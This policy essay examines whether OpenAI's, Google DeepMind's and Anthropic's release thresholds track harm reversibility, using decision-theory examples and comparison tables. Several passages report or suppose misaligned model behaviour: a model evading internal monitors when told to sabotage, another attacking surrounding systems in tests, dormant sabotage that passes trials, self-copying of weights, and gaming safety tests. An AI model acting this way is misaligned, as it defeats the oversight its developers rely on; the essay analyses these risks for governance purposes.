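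This fits the history of chatbot testing fairly well, since many of today's tests, including OpenAI's for sycophancy, grew out of failures in public use. A company that had put the same effort into predicting failures would have gotten some of them wrong.

Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can act on it. Wildavsky, who favored trial and error, agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. But it is hard to tell in advance which harms those are, and a company that begins a trial without knowing may find out when it is too late to prevent the harm.

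In their theory of waiting, the economists Fisher and Hanemann assumed that people can learn without taking the irreversible step, as when biologists study the medicinal properties of plants in a forest that is still standing. An oil company, by contrast, may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil. Fisher and Hanemann agreed with their critics that the case for some action becomes stronger when people can learn only by acting. How much action is justified then depends on how much people need to do before they learn anything.

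Suppose the company gives its model to 5% of users in the first period, and that this trial reveals whether the model is dangerous. The trial brings a benefit of 0.5. If the model proves safe, everyone gets it in the second period, which is worth 9. If the loss is proportional to the number of people exposed, a dangerous model causes a loss of 7.5 instead of 150. Given the 10% chance that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 0.75. But if a single user can cause the whole loss, restricting the trial to 5% of users doesn't reduce it.

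| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, with no way to stop the loss | 10 + 9 − 15 | 4 |
| Release to everyone, and withdraw before any loss | 10 + 9 | 19 |
| Wait, and learn the truth from research | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Trial on 5% of users, loss proportional to exposure | 0.5 + 9 − 0.75 | 8.75 |
| Trial on 5% of users, one user enough for the whole loss | 0.5 + 9 − 15 | −5.5 |

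When the loss is proportional to exposure, the trial is far better than a full release that the company can't reverse, but slightly worse than waiting if researchers could learn the same thing without exposing anyone. The companies' case for learning from public use therefore depends on whether a failure appears only in real use.

When one user can cause the whole loss, a 5% trial is worse than a full release, because the company takes the same risk for a twentieth of the first period's benefit. The company would do better not to release the model at all. Even when the trial would cause only part of the loss, it is worse than a full release if that part is more than about 37%, as it might be if each victim could pass the harm on to others.

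A trial can be too small to reveal a rare harm. If a chatbot gravely injures one user in 500,000 each year, a year-long trial with 50,000 people has about a 90% chance of producing no such injuries, and the company might take their absence as evidence of safety.

### Four tests for drawing the line

To sort harms by reversibility, a company would need to ask whether anyone can repair the harm, how fast it grows, whether people can notice it in time, and whether a small release can reveal it safely. It would also need to consider the harm's size, since a permanent harm can be trivial.

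Whether a harm can be repaired depends on who has to recover, so a company should say whether it means the victim or society. It should also say whether repair would restore what people lost or only compensate them, and ask whether repair is likely. A bank could in principle repay everyone who lost money to a fraudster, but if it can't identify them or refuses to pay, their losses are permanent in practice.

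A harm's speed matters only relative to how quickly people can respond. A harm that takes a month is slow if the company can stop it in a day, but fast if the company needs a year. Harms that spread are especially difficult. If the number of cases doubles every day and a correction takes a week, there will be 128 times as many cases when the correction arrives. The simple formula for cases before a correction assumes a steady weekly rate, so it would greatly underestimate them.

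A slow harm can still be hard to see in time. In Fisher and Hanemann's lake, nutrients from sewage feed algae. When the authorities stop the sewage, the algae don't decline the way they grew, because they hold and recycle the nutrients. Trout may never return if another fish has taken their place, and by the time anglers complain, it may be too late to save the trout. Fisher and Hanemann suggest watching for changes lower in the food chain as an early sign of what will happen to the fish. To catch a slow harm from AI in time, a company would likewise need a sign that appears before the point of no return, and would have to know roughly where that point is. If engineers are forgetting how to run a power grid without AI, for example, regular drills might reveal it years before an emergency does.

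A company can learn about a harm safely from a small release if the harm stays in proportion to the number of users, is common enough to appear among them, and can still be acted on once the company finds it. If a trial leaks the model's weights, the company may learn a great deal, but it can't contain the leak because the model is already public.

The case for a release threshold is strongest when a large harm can't be repaired and correction after release would come too late, because the harm spreads too fast, stays hidden too long or needs only one user to start it. Neither condition is enough alone. Deaths from bad medical advice can't be reversed, but if they happen separately and the company hears of them quickly, a gradual release can keep the number low. A payment system can fail in seconds, but the banks may still restore every account. Under OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable"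 criterion, however, either property is enough.

The tests also apply to the harm of withholding a model. In the two-period example, the harm from waiting is 10. If that means people write their reports a little more slowly, it is tolerable for a while. If it means later diagnoses, some patients will die during the wait, and those deaths are as permanent as any the model might cause. A company could reduce that harm by giving hospitals the model first, provided that a leak or a single misuse there couldn't cause the whole loss.

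## Whether the companies' lines follow reversibility

The companies' release thresholds only partly follow whether a harm can be reversed. All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, which could cause a pandemic that nobody could undo. But two of the three also have thresholds for cyberattacks, from which people can often recover, and none has one for suicides and other deaths that happen one at a time. The amount of damage a single disaster could do explains the thresholds better than whether anyone could repair it.

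### Eight cases

The first table rates eight cases on whether anyone can repair the harm, how fast it grows, whether people would notice it in time, and whether a small release could reveal it safely. Seven are harms, and the eighth, publishing a model's weights, is an act that can lead to most of them. The ratings are judgements about a serious but plausible example of each case.

| Case | Can anyone repair it? | How fast is it? | Would people notice in time? | Could a small release reveal it safely? |
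|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Not the deaths; society could recover slowly | Fast, if the disease spreads | Often only when people fall ill | No; one capable user is enough |
| Cyberattack | Mostly, except for deaths and stolen secrets | Very fast | Outages yes, quiet intrusions often not | Partly |
| Automated AI research | Perhaps not, if people lose control | Months, and speeding up | Partly; clear signs may come late | Hardly; the developer is the main user |
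| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Only if someone finds it | Can lie dormant for years | Often not | Hardly; the model may behave well in a trial |
| Mass manipulation | Opinions often, election results rarely | Usually slow, but elections have dates | Often not | Partly; a trial can't show the effect on a country |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | Dependence often, death never | Slow, then sometimes sudden | Often not | Yes for common failures, no for rare ones |
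| Sexual deepfakes | Hardly, once copies spread | Fast | Usually, but after copies are out | Yes |
| Release of weights | No | Immediate | The release yes, later misuse often not | No |

The second table shows what each company does about the same cases in its main framework.

| Case | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Critical level and a lower tracked level | Thresholds for known and novel weapons |
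| Cyberattack | High and Critical thresholds | Critical level | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Two critical levels | Threshold |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Research Categories; some safeguards at High for cyberattacks | Tracked level | Threshold |
| Mass manipulation | No threshold | Critical level, marked exploratory | No threshold |
| Emotional dependence and self-harm | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
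| Sexual deepfakes | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Release of weights | New review if existing reports no longer apply | Possible if the benefits outweigh the risks | Rules on theft, none on publication |

If companies set release thresholds according to reversibility, they would have less reason to set one for cyberattacks than for sexual deepfakes. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but nobody can delete every copy of an image that thousands of strangers have saved.

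### What the companies write about recovery

Google DeepMind discusses recovery in its recommendations for how well developers should protect a model's weights. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it cites "the difficulty of building defenses" against some of the threats. For cyberattacks, it expects that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft. For manipulation, it cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the defences society already has.

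These are good reasons to protect a model that helps with biological weapons more strictly than one that helps with cyberattacks. Yet Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for all three risks. In biology, it thinks the people who would gain most from the model's help have too few resources to pose much of a theft risk. In cybersecurity, well-resourced states might want to steal the model, but society could adapt. The reasoning about biology leaves out thieves who pass the model on. A state's hackers could steal the weights and leak them, and a small group that could never have broken in could then download them.

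Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for models that can speed up or automate AI research than for models that pose the three misuse risks. On a security scale from RAND, a research organisation, it recommends slightly above level 2 for the misuse risks. It recommends level 3 for a model that has greatly sped up AI progress, because the theft of such a model could harm society's ability to "adapt to and govern powerful AI models", perhaps for a long time. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate a research team's work, because there may be no effective defence against what a thief could build with it. The prospect of recovery therefore affects how much security the company recommends, but not which risks it lists.

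OpenAI considers recovery at its Critical level for biology, where it warns that a highly dangerous new pathogen could kill millions "with few available societal safeguards". It promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches that level, and to better cyberdefence tools when one reaches High for cyberattacks. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. These measures could change the ratings in the table. For example, a country that can detect a new disease within days and make a vaccine within weeks can stop an outbreak that would otherwise become a pandemic.

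Anthropic uses the word "irreversible" for sabotage by a misaligned model. It says a developer should be able to show that its models can't carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". Staff can remove a hidden flaw that a model has put in their code if they find it, but an unnoticed flaw may affect every later model they build with that code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from models the company uses internally. It concludes that catastrophic harm from either is "likely to be mitigated", at least when the cause is misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in certain contexts.

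### Biology, AI research and sabotage

Biology is the clearest case of a line that follows reversibility. Deaths are permanent, a disease can spread faster than officials respond, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop a pathogen that had already been released.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, disagrees. It argues that biological and cyber misuse are relatively low-stakes when the company runs the model itself, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for crude poisons, which many people might try to make but few would use to kill thousands. It is much less reassuring for a contagious disease, because the first successful attempt could also be the largest.

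The same critic makes a point that supports a threshold. OpenAI lists the number of jailbreaks it has found in past releases as possible evidence that its safeguards work. That record is reasonable evidence if the danger comes from a hundred teams misusing the model, but it provides little evidence about one sophisticated team when a single success is unacceptable.

The number of users still matters. When Anthropic revised its security rules in May 2025, it explained that its scenarios for this kind of weapon involved many people getting access to unguarded models. Suppose one user in 100 million is willing and able to carry out an attack with a model's help. A trial with five million users has about a 5% chance of including such a person, while a release to a billion users would include about ten. The trial makes an attack less likely, but an attack that did happen would be no smaller. The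 company also learns almost nothing from a trial in which no attack happens, because there probably wouldn't have been one even if the model were dangerous.

Chemical weapons fit reversibility less well, because a chemical attack can kill thousands of people, but the victims don't infect anyone else and society can recover. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category and uses its biology tests as indicators for both, since it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A company that sorted harms mainly by whether they spread out of control would have more reason to separate the two.

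Automated AI research is also a good match in principle. All three companies fear that progress could become too fast for people to supervise, and OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable". But some of the thresholds take effect late. A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made progress substantially faster than in the past. A threshold for a process that people may be unable to stop should come before the process begins. Google DeepMind's other critical level for AI research is better suited to this because it is based on what a model can do.

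OpenAI's earlier threshold, High, requires only security controls against theft. OpenAI treats High as a milestone by which it should have made progress on the safeguards it will need at Critical. This is reasonable only if enough time passes between the two levels to finish those safeguards, and faster research would shorten that time.

Anthropic's rules for rapid progress may already be in use. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, repeats a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy by November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

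The line for hidden sabotage follows reversibility because nobody can correct sabotage until they notice it. Tests before release may also miss it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a model could take harmful actions so rarely that none occurs during testing. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If employees then give the model a million tasks, it will sabotage about 100 of them.

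OpenAI built tests, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, so a model that seems much better behaved can also be harder to catch if it does misbehave.

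"Unnoticed" is still only a rough substitute for "irreversible". Engineers may find a hidden flaw two years later and repair it before anyone has used it. A model that copies its own weights to a stranger's computer may set off an alarm within a minute, but the copy will still be out of the company's control. Anthropic allows for such cases with the word "generally". If sabotage by a model can be irreversible, OpenAI's treatment is the hardest of the three to explain, because OpenAI puts the relevant abilities in its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level.

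### Deaths, deepfakes and cyberattacks

A death that follows a chatbot's dangerous reply is as permanent as a death from a pathogen. The usual reason for leaving such deaths to monitoring is that one death doesn't cause others and the company can correct the model. This is a good reason if the company finds out about the death, but often it doesn't, especially when the victim was alone and the family never saw the conversation. Anthropic treats sabotage as irreversible when nobody notices it. By the same reasoning, a fault that leads to a death every few weeks can't be reversed while nobody connects the deaths to the model.

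Sexual deepfakes are permanent in a different way, because the victim may keep coming across the picture for years even though the company can ban the person who made it and block similar requests within an hour. OpenAI's policy agenda (2026) lists youth safety under "Safety" but puts deepfakes under "AI resilience in a changing world", along with education and help for workers. There it pairs deepfakes with content provenance, meaning ways to show where an image came from.

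Resilience of this kind works well when the harm depends on deception. If voters can see that a video of a politician is fake, it loses most of its power. But a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake, so a label does little for the victim. Preventing that harm requires stopping the image from being made or shared.

Cyberattacks are the opposite case, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for them although much of the damage can be repaired. During one test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in browser software, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix a flaw and users install the update, an attacker can't use it on those computers again, whereas companies have no comparably quick way to protect the human body.

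But repair depends on somebody doing the work. In a policy paper on cybersecurity, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. The paper also lists problems that have lasted for decades, including insecure software and too little money for maintenance and recovery. A large bank may install an update the day it comes out, while a small water company may have nobody who knows the update exists. Some attacks also do permanent damage. Patients may die if hackers shut down the power to a hospital, and nobody can make medical records private again once hackers have published them.

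So the case for a cyber threshold depends more on the size and speed of the harm than on its permanence. A model that can attack thousands of systems at once could do enormous damage before anyone has time to use the available repairs. Thresholds can help by delaying general access while defenders use the model to find flaws first. A delay of a few months helps more in cybersecurity than in biology if defenders can use that time to fix the flaws attackers would have exploited.

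### Slow social damage

Google DeepMind's point about the lower velocity of manipulation is sound as long as people can see the manipulation happening and respond to it. Suppose a chatbot slowly makes its users more hostile to one ethnic group. The slow pace gives teachers, journalists and the company time to respond if pollsters notice the change in the first year, but it doesn't help if no one notices until violence breaks out.

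The social defences are also less independent than they look. A newspaper can correct a false story, but the correction won't persuade readers who have come to distrust newspapers. Elections add a deadline, because the result stands even after a campaign's effect on voters has worn off. A campaign may take six months to change voters' minds and its effect may last another year, so a vote in the seventh month would come too early for any recovery to matter.

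These considerations support some kind of formal check on manipulation, but they don't show that OpenAI's old persuasion thresholds were right. A test of how convincing a model is can't measure how well a country would resist it. Because of this uncertainty, Google DeepMind calls its manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. That still gives outsiders a rule they can criticise, which OpenAI's main framework no longer does.

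Emotional dependence also develops slowly, but it is usually easier to reverse for one person than for a society. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company can rebuild friendships, perhaps with difficulty. If millions of teenagers become dependent in the same few years, many of them may lack friends who could help. None of the three companies has a threshold for dependence on that scale, and none of the four tests in the first table can be used to judge confidently how hard it would be to reverse.

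### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing weights is the least reversible act in the table, but Google DeepMind can publish the weights of a model at a critical level if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This judgement replaces the usual requirement to secure the weights. The separate condition for external deployment still applies, so the company must find the remaining risk acceptable and, at a critical level, review a safety case. If the company treats publication as an external deployment, as it surely should, a large benefit alone wouldn't be enough. The safety case would also have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards, which would make it very hard to write for a model that helps with biological weapons.

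When OpenAI reviews a model again before publishing its weights, it can look for dangers while it can still act on them. Anthropic has rules against the theft of weights but no separate rule for publishing them.

Publishing a weak model's weights can be justified even though it is irreversible, because the weights can do little harm and researchers can learn a lot from them. But under Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible decisions, a company that compares benefits with risks should also deduct the value of being able to correct the model later. Google DeepMind doesn't mention this deduction. Without it, a company could publish a model whose benefits slightly exceed its known risks, even if waiting six months would reveal whether an unknown risk was serious.

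Publishing a model's weights also makes later releases easier to justify. When Google DeepMind assesses remaining risk, it may consider, as OpenAI does, whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards. A company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs, but nobody can add them to every downloaded copy. One careless publication can therefore lower the apparent risk of every similar model that follows, until society has better defences.

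Anthropic has a procedure that could slow this down. If an argument about other companies' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve it alone. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if competitors' models already pose much the same danger.

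### Scale and ease of measurement

Most of the divisions in the table match the size of the worst plausible disaster. Biological weapons, cyberattacks, runaway AI research and sabotage could each harm thousands of people through a single event or connected chain of events. Sexual deepfakes and self-harm usually affect one person at a time. Manipulation, on which the companies disagree most openly, falls in between because a manipulated election can affect millions of people without killing anyone.

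This explanation works only if harm is measured per disaster rather than totaled across victims. Thousands of separate injuries could reach OpenAI's minimum for severe harm, so a company that cared only about totals would give more attention to dependence and self-harm. Scale also doesn't explain why Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic leaves its criteria for choosing risks to its Risk Reports, so the reason doesn't appear in the policy's table.

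The companies based some of their choices among large dangers on how easy the dangers are to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research could cover energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". OpenAI said that a reason it moved nuclear weapons off its main list was that the risk is hard to measure.

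But ease of measurement can't explain the division between large dangers and everyday harms. A company can count how often a model responds badly to someone who mentions suicide, and OpenAI publishes such counts. It can also test how often a model agrees to make a sexual image from a photograph, using pictures of invented people so that the test hurts nobody. Hidden sabotage is far harder to test, yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have formal levels for it. If the companies had chosen risks by how easy they are to measure, their lists would contain more everyday harms and fewer speculative ones.

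### Cost, law and who gets hurt

A company might also avoid thresholds that would delay its products. The frameworks give some support for this. Google DeepMind argues against stricter security for cyberattacks and manipulation because of its "costs to innovation", and describes its approach as "balancing safety with innovation". But this concern affects how strong the safeguards are, and both risks remain on the company's list.

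OpenAI's thresholds for areas such as biology and cybersecurity placed little burden on the company when it adopted them, because no model had reached them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in those areas. The company later reported that its stricter security in 2026 had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The danger behind those measures was cyberattack, which was on its list, but this seems to be weak evidence against the explanation because OpenAI couldn't have known about the burden when it chose its categories.

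A release threshold for self-harm would have affected almost every new version, because every popular chatbot already talks to people in distress and each version may do slightly better or worse. A biology threshold could go unused for years. This difference could make companies reluctant to set a self-harm threshold, even if they never discussed this effect. Nothing they have published shows that this is why they didn't set one, but the pattern is consistent with it.

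Legal exposure explains the companies' additional documents better than it explains their main frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first lists in 2023, and OpenAI made its current list in April 2025, five months before California passed its law. When the laws arrived, OpenAI added manipulation and loss of control in a separate framework, and Anthropic also used a separate document. Google DeepMind, however, added a manipulation threshold in the same year the European Union published its code, which names manipulation as a risk companies must assess. The law may have influenced that decision, although the company attributes the decision to its own research.

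Legal risk could also discourage a company from publishing a limit for everyday harms. If a company promises that a model will respond badly in no more than 1% of test conversations about suicide and then releases one that does so in 2%, a lawyer for a bereaved family would cite the broken promise. Without a published limit, the lawyer would have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. This motive is plausible, but again there is no direct evidence for it.

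Another explanation is that companies take harm more seriously when it could reach everyone, including their own staff and the politicians who regulate them. A pandemic would threaten the chief executive's family. Deepfakes and dangerous conversations mostly hurt people with little influence over the company, such as teenagers and people who are already ill. This explanation fits the table almost as well as scale does, because a disaster large enough to kill thousands usually threatens people of every kind.

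Manipulation helps to distinguish the two explanations. Politicians have an obvious interest in preventing AI from deciding elections, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for manipulation in their main frameworks. If the influence of the people at risk determined which risks get thresholds, manipulation should be among the likeliest to have one. Its absence makes more sense if the companies think mainly of disasters with a large and visible toll. But the people who bear the everyday harms may still have had less influence on what the companies count as a disaster.

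The size of a single disaster explains most of the companies' lines. Reversibility adds to the case for thresholds on biology, AI research and sabotage, and it seems to affect how strictly Google DeepMind would guard the weights. It doesn't explain either the thresholds for cyberattacks or the lack of thresholds for individual deaths and deepfakes. Measurement also affects which of the large dangers a company is ready to write a rule for.

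### A threshold for every irreversible harm

The best defence of the companies' approach is that a threshold for every irreversible harm would block every release. Suppose a company promised a 95% chance that a model with a billion users would contribute to no deaths in its first year. Each user's yearly risk would have to be below about one in 20 billion. To show that by observation with 95% confidence, the company would have to watch nearly 60 billion users, about seven times the world's population, for a year without the model contributing to a death.

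Nobody applies such a rule to cars, medicines or swimming pools. It would also cause deaths, because some people would have recognised a heart attack sooner with the model's help. And if one company withheld its model, many users would switch to a competitor's. Google DeepMind warns that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

This is a decisive argument against a rule that permits no irreversible harm, but it doesn't rule out a published limit that permits some. Companies already accept some remaining risk for biological weapons, and they could do the same for harms that kill one person at a time.

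Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels give the company a formal step between a full review and no review. They require a decision on the remaining risk but no safety case. Security has to be "adequate" but doesn't have to meet a level that the company recommends for the whole industry.

The example is limited because Google DeepMind has tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment and AI research, all of which were already on its list. The company says it may add more but hasn't proposed one for dependence or self-harm. A capability level would also be the wrong kind of rule for those harms. Almost any chatbot can encourage someone to hurt themselves, so the relevant measure is how often it does so with its safeguards in place.

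A limit on behaviour would suit them better. A company could promise that if a new model does clearly worse than the old one on its self-harm tests, it will either keep the old model for those conversations or publish its reasons for going ahead. That rule would have applied to the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a larger decline, the company could promise to release the model gradually and state the point at which it would stop the release. For the worst results, it could promise not to release the model.

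Published limits would create problems too. Staff might choose easy tests, or train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. The model might also become so cautious that it refused to talk to anyone who sounded sad, which could leave a lonely person worse off. Companies can reduce these problems, but not eliminate them, by letting outsiders hold some of the test questions and by also limiting needless refusals. Exceeding a limit should therefore lead to a review more often than to an automatic ban.

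Sexual deepfakes allow a stricter rule, because refusing to make sexual images of real people does little harm. Wrongly refusing one request in a hundred would annoy some users, whereas the same error rate in conversations about suicide could leave someone without help. A company could therefore demand a very low failure rate for deepfakes before release, even though the harm to each victim is far smaller than the harm from a pandemic.

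The sensible intermediate step before publishing a model's weights is for the company to offer the model only through its own service for a period. It can then watch for misuse and fix the problems it finds before deciding whether to publish. This would let the company learn what it can while it still controls the model, though some dangers would appear only after publication, when people can remove the safeguards.

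All of these checks depend on a company being willing to act on a bad result. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will withhold it, by choice or because they are forced to, once they see signs of trouble. The risk from a model that gives dangerous advice to one user in a million also depends partly on this. A published limit won't make a company willing to act, but staff who find a problem can use it to learn what they are entitled to ask for.
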